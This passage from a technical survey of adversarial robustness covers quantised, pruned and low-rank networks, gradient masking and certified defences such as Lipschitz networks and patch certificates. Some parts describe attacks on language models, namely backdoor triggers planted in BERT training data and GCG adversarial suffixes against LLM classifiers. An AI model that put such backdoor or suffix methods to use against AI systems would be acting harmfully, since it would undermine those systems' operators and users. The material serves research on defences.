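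An attack that uses exact gradients can also stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, with exact gradients through every denoising step. When the researchers continued the attack on 20 pages, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another.

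## Quantised, sparse and low-rank weights

A designer can also restrict the classifier's weights instead of its input. Quantising stores each weight in a few bits, sometimes just one, which represents +1 or −1. Pruning sets most of the weights to zero. A low-rank layer replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones, which contain far fewer numbers. Engineers use all three methods to fit networks onto small devices, and many papers report that the smaller networks also resist adversarial examples.

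### Why coarse weights seemed safer

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) started from a common explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are too linear, so small changes to many pixels add up. They expected networks with binary weights and activations (the values one layer passes to the next) to be less linear and less prone to overfitting. They also suspected that networks that are hard to train would be hard to attack, since training and attacks both follow gradients. That difficulty would make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any of them.

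Coarse weights give a linear classifier no protection. For a given ε, the most an L2 attacker can change the output depends only on the length of the weight vector, so a binary vector and a real-valued one of the same length are equally sensitive. Under an L∞ limit, the largest change depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a given length, that sum is largest when all the weights have the same absolute value, as binary weights do, so binary weights are the most sensitive.

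The earlier classifier with 1,000 weights of size 0.01 was already binary in this sense. An L∞ limit of 0.03 let the attacker change its score by up to 0.3. If the weights followed a normal distribution and the weight vector had the same Euclidean length, the maximum change would be only about 0.24.

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, write out what happens in one layer of a deeper network. If W is the weight matrix, ΔW the rounding error and Δx the perturbation, the output changes by

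(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term is the attacker's effect at full precision, which rounding the weights does not change. The second is the rounding error, and the third is much smaller than the others unless the rounding is very coarse.

Rounding the weights happens once, before any attack begins, and the output can still vary smoothly with the input. Rounding the activations is more like rounding pixels, but inside the network. It can absorb some changes, magnify others and remove the gradient.

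### The first tests of binary networks

Galloway's team compared three kinds of network on MNIST: full-precision networks, networks with binary weights and activations, and binary networks that also multiply their activations by a small learned factor. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the largest network of each kind. For the transfer attack, the team trained a substitute network on the target network's outputs.

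| Network | Single-step attack, ε = 0.1 | Single-step attack, ε = 0.3 | Transfer attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74 | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 89 | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with scaling | 73 | 16 | 54 |

The plain binary network looked by far the most robust under the white-box attack, but the transfer attack, which needs none of its gradients, halved its accuracy. Adding the scaling factor removed the apparent advantage. Galloway and colleagues warned that unscaled binary networks mask their gradients. In one comparison, the binary network's class scores were about four times as large as those of the other networks, and large scores can make the gradient of the loss vanish.

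Galloway's team still claimed better robustness for a scaled variant that randomly redraws one layer's binary weights for every prediction. Under 100 steps of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, one such network kept 71% accuracy, while the best full-precision network kept 1.8%. After 1,000 steps, the random network's accuracy fell to 38%. This attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so the remaining accuracy reflects a failed search. The team explained that the network changes at each step of the attack, a problem that averaging over random draws addresses.

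### Rounded activations, not rounded weights

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with either the weights alone or both weights and activations quantised, and attacked them in five ways. Three attacks had an L∞ limit of about 0.03, and the other two, Carlini–Wagner and ZOO, minimised the L2 change needed to cause a misclassification. The table shows accuracy (%).

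| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 79 | 87 |
| Single-step | 12 | 11 | 66 | 19 |
| Iterative | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO (no gradients) | 0 | 0 | 56 | 83 |

Binary weights alone made almost no difference. With binary activations as well, accuracy stayed at 66% under the iterative attack but fell to 16% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the outputs by randomly changing all the pixels at once. The iterative attack had therefore missed most of the adversarial examples.

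Rounding can also defeat an attack that uses no gradients, as it did with the 2-bit network. ZOO estimates a slope by nudging one pixel up and down and comparing the outputs. The estimate is zero if the nudge is too small to move any activation to a new level, and it can be enormous if an activation does move. The network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO but only 6% under the iterative attack, which used a smooth substitute for the rounding, as BPDA does. Someone who relied on ZOO to check for gradient masking would have concluded that the network was robust.

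### Rescaling the scores

Binary weights alone can cause gradient masking in some networks. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at ε = 8/255. A ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 27% accuracy, and a VGG-16 kept 47%, or 78% when its activations were binary too. The full-precision versions kept almost none. On the ResNet-18, extra steps did not strengthen the attack, and a transfer attack from a full-precision network beat the white-box attack. Both results are signs of masking, although raising ε produced no such sign.

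Bernhard's team found no such effect, perhaps because they kept the last layer, like the first, at full precision. The scores of their weight-quantised networks varied about as much as those of ordinary networks. Gupta and Ajanthan binarised every layer, and weights of ±1 can produce very large scores. Their ImageNet results fit this explanation, because binary networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors, and ordinary PGD broke these networks completely.

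The repair multiplies all the class scores by a positive number β before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's prediction for each input stays the same. Any adversarial example for the rescaled network therefore also works on the original.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 110 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class's probability is then about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero, and the gradient vanishes. Multiplying the scores by β = 0.04 reduces the gap between them to 4.4 and raises the probability to 1.2%, so PGD has a gradient to follow.

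Croce and Hein had shown that dividing scores by a constant can make PGD effective again. Gupta and Ajanthan, who multiply the scores by a factor β, added two ways to choose it. β can't be very small, because it also multiplies the whole gradient. One method sets β so that signals passing back through the network keep their size on average, then lowers it if necessary until the correct class has a probability below 99%. The other searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

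With either rescaling method, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights, and to below 0.5% on all four that also had binary activations. AutoAttack's DLR loss also reduced accuracy to 0% on a ResNet-18 with binary weights, but left 4.6% on a ResNet-18 with both binary weights and activations. Square Attack left 21.5% on that second network, far more than rescaled PGD did.

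Adversarial training gave binary networks real robustness, but less than it gave an ordinary network. Under the strongest attacks tested, the ordinary network kept 47% accuracy and the three binary ones kept between 39% and 42%. Song and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy on unaltered images faster than other networks as weight precision fell. To defend against white-box attacks, they proposed reshaping the weights with a curve borrowed from signal compression, a defence they themselves call a "gradient masking method".

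### Voting among networks of different precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, tried to combine the accuracy of full-precision networks with the supposed robustness of low-precision ones. Their ensemble takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two with 2- to 4-bit weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over four attacks was 26.8%, compared with 11.6% for a single full-precision network.

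Averaging over attacks hides the weakness, because a real attacker would choose the most effective one. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 10.7% to 13.6%. The attacks also look weak, because PGD with changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 should have reduced the undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a simple attack on this ensemble that averages the three networks' class probabilities and runs 100 steps of PGD on the result. It reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a perturbation limit of 0.031, less than a third of the original limit. The designers had already used a smooth substitute for the rounding steps, but their attack ran for only 40 steps and averaged gradients only over the networks that had voted for the winning class. The new loss wasn't ideal either, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three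 networks, but it was enough to break the defence.

### Quantisation results from 2025 and 2026

Eight bits is a common precision on small devices, and quantising to it may have almost no effect on robustness or gradients. *AERIAL* (2026) tests networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For one of these networks, 8-bit rounding neither protected it nor masked its gradient. Under a direct attack with ε = 0.005, the 8-bit versions kept about 22.5% accuracy and the full-precision version kept 22.8%. Perturbations computed at one precision worked almost equally well at the other, and the version trained with quantisation had gradients with a similarity of 0.998 to the full-precision ones.

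*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey, warns that rounding masks the gradients of heavily quantised networks. That reasoning applies to rounded activations but not to rounded weights. The survey also asserts that transfer attacks are often more successful against quantised networks than against dense ones. Bernhard's team instead found that attacks transfer poorly between networks of different precision.

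Transfer was also poor in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), which studies classifiers that store patterns of bits in lookup tables instead of using weights. A single-step attack fooled a conventional substitute model on about 89% of handwritten digits. Of the examples that fooled the substitute, only 3.9% also fooled the weightless network when it represented each pixel with one bit, compared with 23.6% at six bits. The paper warns that attacks not adapted to such preprocessing can make a classifier appear robust. Some of the protection may still be real, as it was when Chen's team rounded the pixel values of handwritten digits.

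*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks are more accurate than full-precision networks under small perturbations, but that their accuracy falls more steeply as ε increases. Quantisation helped little against adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image with an arbitrary pattern. Patches computed on a 32-bit network transferred well. The paper attributes the resistance to small perturbations to distorted gradients, which would make adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

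*GenoArmory* (2025) reports that quantisation lowered the success of attacks on models that read DNA sequences, with a large effect on one model and hardly any on another. It attributes this to flat regions that ordinary quantisation creates in the loss, and reports that models were easier to attack when quantised with a method that removes those regions. However, a flat loss can also be a symptom of gradient masking.

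### Sparse weights

Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, which also contribute least to an attack. If a linear classifier's weights follow a normal distribution and only the largest fifth are kept, an attacker can still change the score by 81% as much as before under an L2 limit and 44% as much under an L∞ limit. Pruning also shrinks the scores of ordinary images, so a smaller change is enough to misclassify them, and retraining can enlarge the remaining weights.

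Sparse networks have nevertheless been more robust in many experiments. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed had higher accuracy under attack than the originals. Several of the methods it surveys combine pruning with adversarial training or take attacks into account when choosing which weights to remove, so sparsity alone may not explain the gains. *Two is Better than One* (2025) concludes that conventional pruning of this kind hasn't fully resolved the trade-off between a network's capacity and its robustness.

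*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its sparse network is "intrinsically more resistant to gradient-based perturbations". It compares this network, which has lost 80% of its weights, with a dense one, using single-step attacks and PGD at five strengths on two image datasets. The sparse network did better in nearly every test, and its advantage was greatest under PGD at medium strengths. The paper takes the widening gap as evidence for its claim.

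Masking could produce the same gap by weakening PGD on the sparse network but not on the dense one. A transfer or query attack on both networks would help separate the two explanations. The networks were also trained with different methods, so a fair test of sparsity needs a dense network trained the same way as the sparse one.

### Low-rank weights and the condition number

The usual argument for low-rank weights relies on the condition number. A matrix W stretches an input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the stretching. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) argues that a smaller κ lowers the bound on how strongly a layer responds to a perturbation. In relative terms, the bound is

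‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

because W stretches δ by at most the largest singular value and x by at least the smallest.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses this argument to explain why language models with low-rank weights lost less accuracy under attack. Reducing the rank removes the smallest singular values, so the smallest one left is larger and κ falls. But in a layer with singular values of 10, 5 and 0.1, removing the last one cuts κ from 100 to 2 and leaves the largest at 10. The layer still stretches a perturbation tenfold if an attacker aims it along the direction of the largest singular value.

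The bound improves only because it no longer covers inputs that lie partly in the discarded direction. If ordinary inputs had only a small component in that direction, the perturbation is as large relative to the signal as before. The smaller loss of accuracy is also weak evidence by itself, since a compressed model may have less accuracy to lose.

Low rank doesn't guarantee a small condition number. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that training in low-rank form can leave the retained singular values badly spread out. It adds a penalty on each layer's condition number to correct this.

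### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained weight matrix and learns only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA against attackers who tamper with the training data. They fine-tuned the language model BERT-large on six two-class text classification tasks. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker flips some training labels at random. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a short string of symbols to some training texts and gives them a chosen label, so that the string later triggers that label.

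LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning under label flipping, noticeably on some tasks, but it resisted backdoors better, by up to 30% on two of the tasks. Raising the rank helped against label flipping and hurt against backdoors. Liang and colleagues argue that a low-rank update leaves less room for a hidden trigger but can also be too simple to handle noisy labels. Rank may not be the only cause, because the low-rank runs used ten times the learning rate of the high-rank and full fine-tuning runs. These experiments don't establish whether LoRA affects resistance to adversarial examples, which don't require tampering with the training data.

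In July 2026, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, applied a low-rank restriction to adversarial training itself. Their method freezes a language model and trains a small correction to its internal state h at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few orthogonal directions. The correction replaces the part of h along those directions with a learned value and leaves the rest unchanged. It has 0.0066% to 0.0203% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

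The table shows how often (%) two attacks changed the label that a classifier gave to a film review, so lower is better for the defender. Both attacks add tokens to the end of the text. GCG uses gradients to help choose them, and the other attack chooses them at random. The full method perturbs the model's internal states during training and updates every weight.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, full training | GCG, low-rank | Random, full training | Random, low-rank |
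|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 10 | 26 | 6 | 38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 14 | 33 | 1 | 14 |

The low-rank defence helped considerably but was weaker than full training in every comparison. On Qwen, random tokens succeeded more often than GCG, a standard sign that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one of the two labels. Either way, the 26% figure understates that model's vulnerability.

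The low rank accounts for only part of the lost robustness. The method also saves computation by generating its training attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 26% of the time without this shortcut and 33% with it. When He's team removed half of the neurons in those layers, the rate rose to 89%, because attacks generated on the copy no longer transferred well to the full model. Together, the low rank and the removal of neurons cut the computation per training step by about 30% on average.

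### Confining training to a weight subspace

Restricting the weights can also prevent masking. Single-step adversarial training takes little compute but can lead to masking, as Tramèr's team found. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tracked this on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 training iterations, the single-step attack and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. By 60,000, the single-step attack raised it far less, so the network was training on perturbations that did little harm.

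Alongside the change, the network's outputs for single-step and iterative examples grew further apart, starting after about 8,000 iterations, and the loss stopped rising steadily with the size of the perturbation. Vivek and Babu added penalties based on such signs to the training loss. They report robustness comparable to that from multi-step adversarial training.

The collapse can be sudden. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, saw accuracy under PGD fall to zero within one pass through the training data, while accuracy on the single-step training examples rose. At the same moment, the gradients of individual images with respect to the weights grew sharply. Li's team tried to prevent this by limiting where the weights could go:

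1. Run single-step adversarial training and save the weights twice per pass, stopping before the collapse.
2. Find the main directions in which the saved weights vary. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept 80.
3. Return to the starting weights and train again, allowing changes only along those directions.

If the columns of P are the chosen directions and g is the usual gradient for the weights w, each update with step size α is

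w ← w − α P Pᵀ g

The collapse did not occur, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 reached nearly 50%, compared with about 40% for ordinary single-step training. It passed 51% when Li and colleagues used larger perturbations in training. That is close to the result of training on ten-step PGD, which takes much more computation.

Keeping these weight gradients small does not by itself mask the gradient an attacker follows, which is taken with respect to the image. PGD drives a network's accuracy to zero after the collapse that the method is meant to prevent, so the 51% accuracy is good evidence that the collapse did not happen, though a stronger attack could still lower it. The robustness comes from adversarial training. The 80 directions help because they come from before the collapse, when the single-step examples were still harmful enough to learn from.

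## Constraints that come with a proof

Quantised and low-rank layers can amplify a perturbation as much as ordinary layers do. A designer can instead limit the amplification directly, which can make it possible to prove that no small change to an image alters its predicted label.

### From a limit on amplification to a certified radius

A classifier network F turns an image x into a list of class scores. It has a Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

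‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

with both lengths measured in L2. If L is 3, moving the image by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.3. Unlike a gradient, this limit holds for changes of any size.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, explain how to turn L into a certificate. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by a margin M. A perturbation δ lowers the correct score by a and raises the rival's by b, so the lead shrinks by a + b. The scores move by at most L‖δ‖ in total, which means that a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

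‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which is about 0.354 when M = 0.5 and L = 1. Researchers usually test L2 certificates at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This image would be certified at the first two radii but not the third.

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is known in advance, a certificate takes only one run of the network. It involves no attack or gradient, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. A system that rounds its input can't get this kind of certificate, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can make its output jump, which no finite L allows. For a weight-space classifier, a certificate would require bounding how far the fitted weights can move when the image changes, then multiplying that bound by the classifier's own L.

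### Why ordinary training gives a useless bound

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. ReLU, the usual activation function, sets negative numbers to zero and has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network.

After ordinary training, this bound is usually very large. For example, ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An image with a margin of 0.5 then has a certified radius of about 0.0003, less than a tenth of a grey level on one pixel. A certified radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 204.

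The product is also pessimistic, because consecutive layers may stretch most in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

A better estimate of L would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because such networks really are sensitive. Brau and colleagues found that the margin of one CIFAR-10 image in an ordinary network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100 or so. In a network built to have L = 1, the same image had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. The margin therefore does not indicate robustness unless L is known.

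### Keeping every layer at 1

Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so their norm is 1. The product bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is therefore also 1 at any depth, and the bound is exact.

One way to get such layers is to add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which is zero when W is orthogonal. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. A stricter method builds W from other numbers by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. The network BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

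W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reflects the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Training can change V freely. V has few columns, which saves computation, but W has full rank, and the proof depends only on its being orthogonal.

A third method starts with orthogonal weights and lets training only rotate or reflect them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, approximate each small rotation with a few matrix multiplications and remove the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also had to replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore shifts some channels by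 one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for a useful certificate. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and the same predictions, but the margins shrink by the same factor. Training must therefore also increase the margins, for example with a loss that penalises any margin below √2·L·ε. These networks can't give every image a large margin, so BRONet's loss stops rewarding further increases in margins that are already large. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, this raised certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 from 26.9% to 29.0%.

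### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certificates for L∞ limits often use a different proof, interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value when every pixel can move by up to ε. The true value always lies within these bounds, but they can be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both double a pixel that lies between 0.47 and 0.53, so each ranges from 0.94 to 1.06. If the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the method gives a range from −0.12 to 0.12, although the difference is always zero.

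In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network called AD-CERT to keep these intervals narrow and to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. A slower verifier then looks for the proofs by splitting the problem into cases. The table shows accuracy (%) for AD-CERT and the two L2 networks. LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies among L2 methods whose guarantee does not depend on random sampling.

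| Images and network | Limit | Unaltered | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | L2, 72/255 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | L2, 36/255 | 41.0 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | L2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | not reported |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |
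| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, AD-CERT | L∞, 2/255 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, AD-CERT | L∞, 8/255 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 |

For AD-CERT at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies within a range less than one point wide. BRONet's range at 72/255 is 14 points wide, partly because its certificates use a single L for all images, although the network may be less sensitive near a particular image. For LipNeXt, the only upper limit on robust accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

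A missing certificate doesn't mean that a network is fragile. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 has the same architecture as AD-CERT and keeps more accuracy under AutoAttack, at 42.0%. But when Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the teacher for the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it proved none of them safe.

### The price in accuracy

That teacher classifies 73.6% of unaltered images correctly, about 20 points more than AD-CERT. The gap between certified networks and the best uncertified ones is larger. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that keeps 74% accuracy under attack, while the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%. That figure is for SortNet, an earlier network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under L∞.

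The loss of accuracy is smaller at small L2 limits. LipNeXt reaches 92.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference classifier in *VanillaBench* (2026). On ImageNet, LipNeXt is well below the roughly 80% of an ordinary network.

Accuracy on unaltered images falls as the radius grows. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for limits of 36/255 and 1, and their accuracy on unaltered images was 57.0% and 41.0%, respectively. An older CIFAR-10 network in their comparison shows the same trade-off. Without extra training images, it has certificates for 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 43.3% for LipNeXt, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 71.6%, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%.

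Part of the lost accuracy seems to come from small networks and too little data. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt's layers four times as wide, its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0% for perturbations up to size 1. LipNeXt's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 required training images made by a diffusion model. Further progress may be possible, since a theorem shows that some networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same limit, though it doesn't show that training will find a good one.

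Randomised smoothing avoids redesigning the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes win shares p and q of the votes, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The method works because averaging over noise limits how quickly the vote can change, which is again a Lipschitz bound. But the true shares are unknown, so a certificate needs thousands of runs of the network per image and has a small chance of being wrong, which researchers usually keep below 0.1%.

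### Why an estimate of L is not enough

CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates L instead of bounding it. It computes the gradient at random points near an image, estimates the largest gradient in that neighbourhood from the sample, and converts that estimate into a safe distance.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how this fails. Take a fragile network g and put a staircase function in front of it:

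h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

This rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, it hardly changes an ordinary image. Rounding makes the gradient zero except at the edges of the steps, which a random sample almost never hits. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and rates it extremely robust, although it is about as fragile as before.

CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite L, which a staircase function does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each vertical jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up one millionth of each step, a function of one number has a slope of a million on each ramp, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of 1,000 random points lands on one. CLEVER's estimate is therefore still wrong, even though the function now meets its conditions.

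The failure can also happen by accident, when an activation function flattens out and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The CLEVER score doesn't indicate when this has happened. Goodfellow's examples establish that a good score can't serve as a certificate, because CLEVER only estimates a bound, though they don't show how often the score is misleading on ordinary networks.

Lipschitz certificates can go wrong in a similar way if the software underestimates a layer's norm. The power method, a common way to estimate the norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. If the matrix doubles the vector's first entry and leaves the second unchanged, starting from (0.1, 0.995) gives a first estimate of about 1.01. The true norm is 2, so stopping there would nearly double the certified radius.

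Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, starting from the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm. For the same matrix, this gives √5, or 2.24. Replacing W with WᵀW squares the singular values, so the largest one dominates the sum. Taking an extra square root to undo the squaring gives 2.03, and a second round gives 2.001. If the iteration stops early, the certificate is smaller but still valid.

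### Patches and features with a narrow view

Lipschitz bounds don't help against adversarial patches, because an attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph, but the change it makes can have an L2 norm as large as 55, far beyond any certified radius above. A certificate against patches has to use their limited area instead.

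One approach restricts the architecture so that each feature depends only on a small window of the image. Suppose the windows are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels. Along one side of the image, a window touches the patch only if it starts at one of 32 + 17 − 1 = 48 positions, and at most six windows do. In two dimensions, the patch can touch at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 windows, wherever it is. For a patch of width p, windows of width r and a spacing of s, the limit is

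k = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉²

Each window casts one vote for a class. The attacker can move at most k votes from the correct class to a rival, which shrinks the lead by up to 2k, or 72 votes here. If the correct class has 400 votes and the nearest rival has 250, the lead is 150, so no patch of this size can change the result. With a lead of 60, the proof no longer applies, although an attack might still fail.

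The argument depends on both restrictions. In an ordinary deep network, most late features depend on a large part of the image, so a patch could corrupt nearly all of them. And if the network added up unlimited scores instead of votes, one corrupted feature could outweigh all the others. The drawback of small windows is that they often contain too little of an object to identify it.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) lists PatchGuard and BagCert among the defences with small windows, and contrasts them with defences that cover parts of the image with masks. PatchCleanser, the best-known masking defence, works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks such that at least one will cover the patch completely, wherever it is:

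1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it completely and the classifier predicts the correct label, so the predictions can't all be the same wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second step, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second step under the mask that hides the patch. The final answer is therefore correct for any patch the masks can cover.

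*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchCleanser loses much less accuracy than Lipschitz networks do, because a classifier can often recognise an object with part of it hidden.

Traffic signs are harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another, for patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks had not learned to classify partly covered signs. Training them on masked images raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

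The same study also tried real adversarial patches, and accuracy with the retrained networks was 80.9% and 85.7%. These are loose upper bounds on accuracy under attack, because the patches targeted the undefended network. The certified figures hold for any patch of that size, but each image took 666 runs of the network, one for each of 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks.

### What a certificate leaves out

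A patch certificate doesn't cover a larger patch or, unless the proof allows for it, a second one. Similarly, an L2 certificate doesn't cover perturbations longer than its radius. A larger version of BRONet is certified on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy was 21.0% under an L∞ attack at 8/255. That attack's perturbations can have an L2 length of up to 443/255, twelve times the certified radius.

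An L2 certificate at 108/255 also covers every L∞ change of up to 108/√3072, or about 1.9 pixel levels. The larger BRONet has such certificates for 42.5% of images, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at an L∞ limit of 2/255. Norm-based certificates of this size don't cover ordinary changes such as rotating a photograph, which can alter many pixels by large amounts.

A certificate also proves only that the predicted label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. Testers can exclude stable mistakes from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels. Someone using the system does not know them, so they cannot tell from the certificate whether a prediction is correct.

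Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that, because of rounding, computed a Lipschitz constant of zero for a toy network with very small weights, even though arbitrarily small changes around an input of 0 change the network's answer. The paper's own certifier avoids this error by using exact fractions.

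Even when the certifier calculates exactly, the network still rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three ordinary networks for false certificates from the exact certifier. They existed only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a PGD search found no false certificate for any test image.

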